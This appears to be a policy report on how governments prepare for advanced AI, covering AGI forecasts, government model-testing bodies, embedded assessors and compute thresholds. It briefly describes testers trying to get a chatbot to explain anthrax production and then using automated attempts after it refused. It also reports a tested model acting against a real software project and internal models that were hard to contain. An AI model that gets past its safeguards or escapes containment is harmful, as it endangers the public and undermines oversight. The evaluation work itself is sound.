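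It isn't clear whether the Commission has taken up the idea. A report commissioned immediately would have been due in about June 2026. The Commission would struggle to dismiss the subject as too speculative, because its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The expected date therefore moved up by more than two decades within one seven-year budget cycle.

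### How soon is AGI expected?

Negele and colleagues described the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, as one plausible but very uncertain scenario. Prominent forecasts from late 2026 give earlier dates. In October, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within two to three years, which would mean late 2028 to late 2029. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Government Office for Science consulted Legg, among other outside experts, on its scenarios.

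These dates are not directly comparable. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, Legg's "minimal" version requires less, and the European researchers ask only about economically useful work. Hassabis and Legg also help run a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them unusually good information and a commercial interest in sounding confident. A government would be unwise to adopt either man's forecast as its central assumption.

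Forecasts of when AGI will arrive affect how a government should plan. If AGI might arrive in 2028, anything that takes three years to set up, such as a new regulator or a reformed benefits system, has to start before the evidence is conclusive, while measures that take three months can wait for a trigger. A plan written for 2035 is useful in 2028 only if somebody has worked out which parts the government could bring forward.

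### Recognition in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name promises more than it should, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to ABC News' report on the announcement (2026), its purpose is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has four leaders:

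- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

Accounts of the White House AI task force's mandate differ in emphasis. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would examine possible regulation and safeguards as well as ways to benefit from the technology, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's headline, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), suggests nearly the opposite. Both may be accurate, since *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

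The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. This gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members asked the president's science advisers to assess risks related to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", but not unemployment.

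The most practical part of the work is a reporting system, to be built by Michael, through which AI companies would warn the government early of security breaches, hacks and other problems. These reports could show officials problems that never appear in public products. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord that AI executives signed in September is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

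The American arrangement has the opposite strengths to the British one. Four senior officials who report to the president can turn a conclusion into an order far faster than a scientific office can persuade thirteen departments, but they lack a permanent staff for looking ahead. Clayton's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), now chairs America's planning for AI. It used to have a long-range forecasting unit, the Strategic Futures Group, which produced a report on global trends every four years. Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished it, and in a fact sheet ODNI accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. Whether or not that charge is fair, 120 days is a short time to replace the unit.

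In China, the Politburo discussed AGI as early as April 2023 at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping, according to Negele and colleagues. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models were showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), knew of no stronger statement about existential risk in a Chinese outlet of that standing. Party journals signal to officials which concerns are legitimate, so the essay makes it safer for a ministry to propose precautions, but it doesn't show that any ministry has a plan.

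The evidence from the other four countries is thinner. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the science minister to write a national AI plan every three years, and Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the government to adopt a basic plan. Neither law obliges planners to consider AGI, which on Hassabis's forecast could arrive within a single Korean planning cycle. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include loss of control among the risks of AI. Negele and colleagues call Singapore an emerging leader in AI safety diplomacy because it brought researchers from many countries together to agree on priorities for safety research, in a document known as the Singapore Consensus. The document is a plan for scientists and doesn't cover what Singapore's own ministries would do if the research failed to keep up.

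Official recognition of AGI is therefore a weak test of preparedness. A government can easily say that superintelligence may be dangerous, and a careful plan can avoid the word.

### Should governments plan for slow change instead?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would question much of this effort. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate what a model can do from its use in products and its wider effects. Even if capability advances very fast, they expect use and wider effects to follow slowly, because hospitals have to run trials, firms have to reorganise, and courts have to settle who is liable. Safety requirements slow adoption further in high-stakes work.

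They conclude that governments should favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and adapt whatever its cause. Measures that build it include stronger cyber defences, AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They are wary of policies designed around superintelligence, especially restrictions on who may have powerful models. If such restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, society becomes less resilient because one failure can do more damage.

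The usual reply is that planning for several futures already includes the slow ones. Britain's scenarios partly support this. In Slow Burn, AI spreads about as fast as electrification did in the early twentieth century, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour. A policy that passes the test in both Slow Burn and Take-Off should therefore suit Narayanan and Kapoor too.

However, the British scenarios leave out the future they describe, in which AI is highly capable but hospitals, firms and courts are slow to adopt it. Adoption is low only in Slow Burn, where capability is also low. In the three scenarios with highly capable AI, adoption scores 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that slow adoption of highly capable AI could happen, and that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. A sixth scenario would fill this gap. It would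 also be useful to people who expect rapid change, because a few criminals could use advanced AI even if few organisations do.

The argument for slow change is weakest on misuse. Slow adoption protects jobs because employers take time to reorganise, but a hacker can use AI without the approvals a hospital would need. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, and that the best protection is to secure the targets. This is persuasive for software that can be patched quickly, but less so for old industrial equipment or biology, where defences take years to build.

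Both sides support many of the same measures, such as having governments employ people who understand AI and learn about incidents early. They disagree about expensive or restrictive measures, such as licensing developers or redesigning the welfare state in advance. Triggers are a partial compromise, since a government can prepare such a measure now and adopt it only if a specified sign appears. This works for job losses, which build up over months, but works badly for a dangerous model that its developer is using internally.

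### Questions to ask of a country

1. Does a named public body regularly assess the most capable AI models for ministers, and has it published an assessment in the past year?
2. Do the government's published scenarios include both AGI within five years and highly capable AI that spreads slowly?
3. Can the government point to a law, budget or programme that it changed after testing it against those scenarios?
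4. Has it published at least one trigger, with the measurement, the level, the official responsible and the action that would follow?

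## Government bodies that test AI models, and their access, staff and money

A government that can test frontier models doesn't have to rely on what companies say the models can do. Most of the bodies that test models are AI security institutes, and most of them need a company's consent to test its models. Britain has a well-funded institute with experienced staff. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends about an eighth as much. The EU has legal powers over developers that Britain and the United States lack, but it has struggled to hire people to use them.

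### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos in 2026 much as governments test most models. Anthropic provided the model voluntarily, AISI tested how well it could hack and published the results, and Anthropic decided how to respond to them.

What testers can learn depends on which version of a model they receive. They can check how well the safeguards work on the version a company plans to sell, which refuses dangerous requests, but they need a version with some or all of those refusals removed to see what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Companies may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards under agreements that the American testing centre signed in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

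The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at AISI testing a chatbot's safeguards by trying to get it to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Automated attempts are useful because a safeguard that nearly always works can still fail against a persistent attacker. If a model refuses 99 per cent of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

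The cyber team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test to measure hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, from first entry to final damage. The range gives better evidence of danger because real attacks take many steps and a model may fail at any of them, but it is slower and more expensive to build. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, mentions models that can work independently for days, so each attempt may now take days too.

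Biology is harder to test, since no responsible laboratory would let a model help make a pathogen. One alternative is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with only the internet to help them, and 30 out of another 100 complete it with an AI model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. A trial like this can take weeks, and the result applies only to people with similar skills, so testers need agreed methods. On 24 November the American centre asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

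Testers also need their own containment measures. In July 2026, for example, a model that AISI was testing acted against a real software project. AISI later analysed the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

AISI shares its results with the company, British policymakers and sometimes allied governments. Its cyber team also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can warn the organisations most at risk. Such warnings may be the most useful response to a bad result if a government can't stop the release. However, nobody in Britain has to act on a finding, and AISI cannot make a company delay a model's release while it finishes a test.

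### Two routes to testing in the United States

AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

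CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so either side can change the terms of access. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research.

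In June 2026 President Trump created a second route by signing Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in four steps:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
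- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order rules out using any of this as authority for a compulsory licence. It also leaves two large gaps. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify. And the 30 days come before a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for internal use might never reach the government, although developers can ask about models still under development.

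The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but didn't publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

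It makes sense for the government to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them or to hide what they can do, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry officials most. These risks hardly apply to publishing the testing procedure, and smaller developers, foreign governments and Congress have good reason to know how a company enters the process and who sees the results.

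The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises giving the NSA director authority both to set the standard and to judge which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already do classified work for the government, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. The checks would add time to a process that lasts only 30 days, but they would allow a second group of experts to review the assessments without giving away any secrets.

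CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. In August, Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre still contributes to public work on testing methods. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks and the first from its partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

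### Europe's divided arrangements

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the Western bodies, since it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can compel access to them. Much of what it publishes is guidance on complying with the Act, so outsiders learn more about its expectations than about any particular model. Negele and colleagues found that only one of its six units was devoted to AI safety, while the others covered areas such as innovation policy, robotics and health.

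The Office has no national security mandate, which also limits what it can do with a test result. If it finds that a model can plan attacks on power grids, it can take this up with the company as a breach of the AI Act, but member states are responsible for preparing their own defences. The finding helps them do that only if someone in each national government can understand it and knows how to respond.

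France's testing body would be INESIA, a consortium of existing evaluation and security institutes. The national security secretariat and the economics ministry's enterprise directorate supervise it jointly. INESIA has no separate legal structure and cannot compel companies to cooperate. It has taken part in joint tests with foreign institutes.

Germany had no equivalent body when Negele and colleagues published their study in December 2025. Its expertise was scattered across places such as the Federal Office for Information Security. The government had made no concerted effort to recruit leading AI specialists, and many of the best-qualified Germans worked in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes. It isn't clear whether this has changed in the year since.

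Germany has a good case for not creating its own copy of AISI. Testing the same model in all 27 EU countries would be wasteful, the EU's AI Office already has the legal powers, and Germany's information security office understands hacking better than a new body would. The case against a small central team is weaker, because a warning from Brussels about a dangerous model might concern hospitals, the army and the intelligence services at once. Without a lead body, each ministry could assume that another was dealing with it.

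### The Asian institutes and the international network

The Asian institutes are mostly part of larger research organisations and do not regulate companies. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body better known for cybersecurity and professional exams. The institute brings several ministries together and has published guides to AI evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). South Korea opened one later that year inside a state electronics laboratory, and the AI Basic Act has since given it a statutory basis. Both rely largely on cooperation with developers.

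Singapore gave the job of testing AI models to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. This makes it easier to hire researchers but leaves the institute further from the security services. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners, which suits research better than urgent testing of an unreleased American model. Judging by their public roles, none of these four institutes has national security as its main purpose.

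In China, several organisations share the work. A group of universities and research institutes set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign institutes. One participant, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, helped lead the World Internet Conference study of 24 countries. These bodies can do serious research, but the internet regulator is responsible for the legally required checks. It makes many providers of public chatbots complete a security assessment before launch. Much of the assessment concerns material that the state prohibits, and less of it concerns whether a model could escape human control.

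Governments cannot all get the same access to every American model, so sharing test results would save a lot of effort. Sharing results is the main purpose of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members include the UK, the US, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China or India. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The exercises are useful because two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model if one gives it different tools or more time.

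The network can't give its members access they don't already have. A company may let AISI test a model on condition that the details stay confidential, and Britain might then be unable to tell Japan much. But any institute with enough computing power can test open-weight models without asking, because anyone can download them. AISI has measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks, which gives other countries a rough idea of when a capability found in a closed American model will become available to everyone.

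### Budgets, staff and pay

According to RAND's 2025 study, Britain's AI Security Institute had £100 million in initial funding and a further £240 million pledged that year, while the EU AI Office had a starting budget of €46 million. By mid-2026 the institute put its funding at £66 million a year. At that rate, the £240 million pledge would last a little over three and a half years.

| Body | Money | Staff | Pay and hiring rules |
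|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Special allowances; most offers for one 2026 post between £65,000 and £145,000 |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Very small, with departures in 2026 | A House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" |
| EU AI Office | €46 million at the start | More than 125 in 2025, on the Commission's count | EU pay scales and slow hiring |
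| France's INESIA | Less stable than AISI's, according to critics | Drawn from existing institutes | Less flexible than AISI's |
| Germany | No equivalent body in December 2025 | Spread across ministries and agencies | No concerted recruitment of top specialists |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The European sum is a starting budget, not an annual one, and the AI Office's staff also write guidance and promote innovation. Figures for the Asian institutes are scarce, partly because most share staff and money with a parent organisation. But the gap between Britain and the United States is too large to be due to accounting differences. Britain has about a sixth of the EU's population, yet AISI's annual budget is about €75 million at the exchange rate RAND used, well above the AI Office's starting budget.

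Congress may narrow the gap. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on expert hires. The law would stop a future commerce secretary from closing CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

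The British government gets around its own salary scales by adding an allowance to basic pay. The August 2026 advertisement offers a technical programme manager up to £145,000, made up of a basic salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also makes pension contributions of nearly 29 per cent, but only on the basic salary. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much, so the institute also tries to attract people by promising early access to unreleased models and direct influence on the government. Pay exemptions of this kind helped it recruit a team of leading researchers within three months of its creation in 2023.

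Bodies that test AI models need computing power as well as money for staff. AISI has priority access to part of a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Japan has a publicly available supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips. But Prabhakar and colleagues caution that a machine's size is a poor guide to who can use it. If an institute has to wait behind university physicists for computing time, the machine will be of little help in the week before a model's release.

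### Independence and security clearance

A testing body can come under pressure from ministers who want good news about an industry they are promoting, and from companies that threaten to end their cooperation. The American centre, CAISI, is the clearest example of political pressure. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

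In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

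Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen. The centre's closeness to the president makes him more likely to hear a warning, but it also makes the public less likely to hear one, particularly now that the centre no longer publishes its test reports. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test vehicles and share the data with the public. Carmakers can dispute the results but can't easily persuade officials to hide them.

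AISI is not very independent of ministers either. It is part of the technology ministry, which also runs a unit with up to £500 million to build up Britain's own AI capacity. Britain has negotiated a £31 billion investment agreement involving American technology companies, some of which build the models AISI tests. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Downing Street reads AISI's results because of these connections, but a finding damaging to a major investor would also go to people who had worked hard to win the investment.

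Many of AISI's senior staff used to work for the companies they now assess. Leung came from OpenAI, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This would be hard to avoid, because few people elsewhere have built frontier models. A government can reduce the risk of conflicts of interest by having staff declare their financial interests, keeping them off tests of a recent employer's models and publishing results by default.

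Staff need security clearance to work with classified intelligence, and testers who know how hostile states operate will design better tests. AISI may be able to employ people of any nationality, but its advertisement requires a clearance for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years. This shuts out many good researchers, because AI researchers often move between countries. In the American framework, independent scientists without clearance can't see the threshold, so they can't question the results.

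### Getting a result to someone who can use it

The American executive order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for the framework. They must consult the White House and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has the agreements with companies and some of the people who know how to test models, but NIST is only one of the bodies consulted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the division of technical work unclear and noted that the order relies on existing budgets.

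A White House official said CAISI's leaders were moved because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The president's AI task force, set up in October, may help with such problems. Its members include the vice-president, JD Vance, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent's department shares responsibility for the testing framework, so he could settle some disputes at the task force's meetings. It's less certain that the task force can settle who would take charge if a test went badly.

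In Britain, one institute, AISI, clearly leads on testing, but regulators for medicines, finance, communications and other fields hold the powers to act on its findings. If AISI found that a model gave dangerous medical advice, the medicines regulator might be able to act against a product that used the model, but probably not against the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised this disconnection between testing and enforcement. A written agreement to send certain findings to named regulators, who must answer within a fixed number of days, would close part of the gap without a new law.

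### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators more access than most governments have had. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, access similar to that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

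| | Government testers in the UK and US | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Mainly models the company has offered for testing | Some of the company's internal work, within agreed limits |
| When | Often shortly before release | While the company is developing and using models |
| Classified knowledge | Yes | Not as part of the role |
| Who controls publication | The government, subject to confidentiality terms | The assessor, subject to the company's redactions |
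| Can they force a change? | No | No |

Embedded assessors can notice problems that a short test of a finished model would rarely reveal, such as a company using a powerful model internally without proper monitoring, or managers ignoring a safety team's objections. Government testers are better placed to assess dangers that depend on secret information, such as whether a model could break into a particular military system. They can also brief a minister on their findings the same day.

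Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access but overstates their power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't choose a different one. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, as OpenAI's assessors do at OpenAI. Both can put strong pressure on the companies by publishing their findings, provided that the redactions remain narrow.

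The arrangements weaken a common objection to closer government access, that outsiders inside a laboratory would slow the work or leak its secrets. A company that can admit six people from a non-profit can probably admit two officials with security clearance. Governments could ask for this without waiting for legislation, and use the embedded assessors' published reports until officials are admitted.

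### Is voluntary access enough?

One argument for voluntary access is that companies have cooperated. Five have signed agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In return, companies get free testing by experts who know things their own staff don't, and some public trust. Voluntary access was also quick to arrange, and AISI was testing models before a bill to authorise the work could have passed.

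Cooperation may also produce better access than a legal demand would. AISI has tested companies' models and learned about their development methods, and CAISI may receive versions without safeguards. If a statute listed what a developer had to provide, the developer's lawyers might hand over only that. Engineers on both sides might stop speaking freely if anything they said could become evidence in an enforcement case.

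Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI only months after giving it an earlier Mythos model. AISI had lost neither skill nor money in between, but its access still depended on an American company's decision. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the American framework could fail: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

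Companies are also unlikely to refuse testing at random. If a company offered nine of its ten models and withheld the one that worried its own staff, its participation rate would be 90 per cent, but the government would have missed the model that most needed testing. A testing body that wants to keep its access may also soften its public criticism without being told to. AISI's blunt warning about Mythos suggests that it hasn't done so, but Anthropic had already called the model too dangerous to release, so the warning did the company little harm. A report that contradicted a developer just before an important launch would be stronger evidence that AISI doesn't soften its criticism.

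Routine testing should rely on cooperation, but cooperation can break down when a company's interests diverge from the government's. A government could keep its voluntary agreements and hold a legal power in reserve for companies that refuse, much as most firms let tax inspectors see their books without a court order because they know inspectors could get one. The power might rarely be used, but it would change the consequences of refusing.

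A legal power to demand access to models would do little good without skilled staff, and the EU is a cautionary example. A country starting from nothing should probably hire testers first, because they can begin with open-weight models and whatever access companies will grant. It should add the legal power soon after, since a company is most likely to refuse access to the model that a government most needs to see.

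### Questions to ask of a country

1. In the past year, has a public body tested a frontier model from each leading developer before release, and published at least a summary of what it found?
2. Can that body see models in internal use, and what happens if a company says no?
3. Does it have funding for several years, and can it pay enough to hire people who have built or tested frontier models?
4. When a test finds a serious danger, which named official has to respond, and by when?

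## Which AI systems the rules cover, and how the rules are updated

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models they cover, which is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, so laws written with companies like Anthropic in mind may not cover many of its models.

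### Five ways to define what a law covers

Legislators can use five main criteria, and several laws combine them:

- **Training compute.** A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chip use. But it measures what went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.
- **Measured capability.** America's voluntary testing framework uses a classified test of hacking ability. This comes closest to what governments worry about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply. The tests may not keep up either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.
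- **Company size.** California places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares universities and start-ups, at the risk of missing a small company with a dangerous model.
- **Type of use.** The EU's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, whatever the size of the model. This works less well for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses.
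- **Number of users.** South Korea requires foreign AI companies with a million daily users in the country to appoint a local representative. User numbers are a good guide to how many people a faulty product could harm, but a model in internal use has no public users at all.

### Working out a model's training compute

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

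Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in that part count.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
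|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

An inspector can check such an estimate against the hardware. Prabhakar and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for V3. Each chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at standard precision, which gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP if every chip ran at full speed. Chips typically reach a third to a half of that speed in training, so the total is between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the estimate in the table.

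A fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the systems with a given ability as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for an ability to a third every year, one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single training run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

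McCandlish's disclosure includes later training as well as the first stage, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But a reply to the post notes that the disclosure says only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10²⁶. If they do, California's law still covers the models that matter most today, though perhaps not successors trained with less compute.

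Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes it trains models more efficiently, and that extra burden makes the proposal easier to trust. The lower threshold would also cover Llama 3.1, which newer models have overtaken, but that seems acceptable if the duties on older models are light. If efficiency improves threefold a year, however, the change offsets only about two years of these gains.

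### Where five laws draw the line

The EU AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Companies must document all of these models, and must also assess and reduce the risk from those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, though the company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that include its capabilities and number of users.

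South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the training-compute threshold for its safety rule to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad, serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. When the decree took effect in January 2026, the science ministry said no existing model met all these criteria. The Act has separate duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions.

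California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later training by the developer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same compute threshold and revenue test.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They set no compute threshold, so the same rules apply to small and very large models.

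These definitions fail for a powerful model that its developer never releases, a small model that becomes strong through later training or extra computation at run time, and a large team of agents built on small models.

| Law | Compute threshold | Unreleased model | Small but strong model | Team of agents on small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Unclear | If the Commission designates it | Only through its models or a listed use |
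| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with two other conditions | Apparently not | Only in a high-impact use | Only in a high-impact use |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Yes, above the threshold | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Yes, above the threshold | No | No |
| China's generative AI measures | None | No | If offered to the public | If offered to the public |

The British, Japanese and Indian frameworks have no binding definition of a frontier model to test in this way.

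### Models that companies never release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a law that applies only on release would not cover the most dangerous models.

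Figures Anthropic published ten days later show how large the gap is. The company had three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic was already using the November model internally.

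Internal use also speeds up the next round of development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that automate more and more of the work of building their successors. It proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A regulator who knew only about released products would not have this information.

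The EU's AI Act does not make clear whether it covers models that companies use only internally. Its duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that. One recital, which explains the law but creates no duties itself, exempts purely internal processes that affect neither a product nor people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company that used an unreleased model only in its own San Francisco offices would have a good argument that the Act didn't apply.

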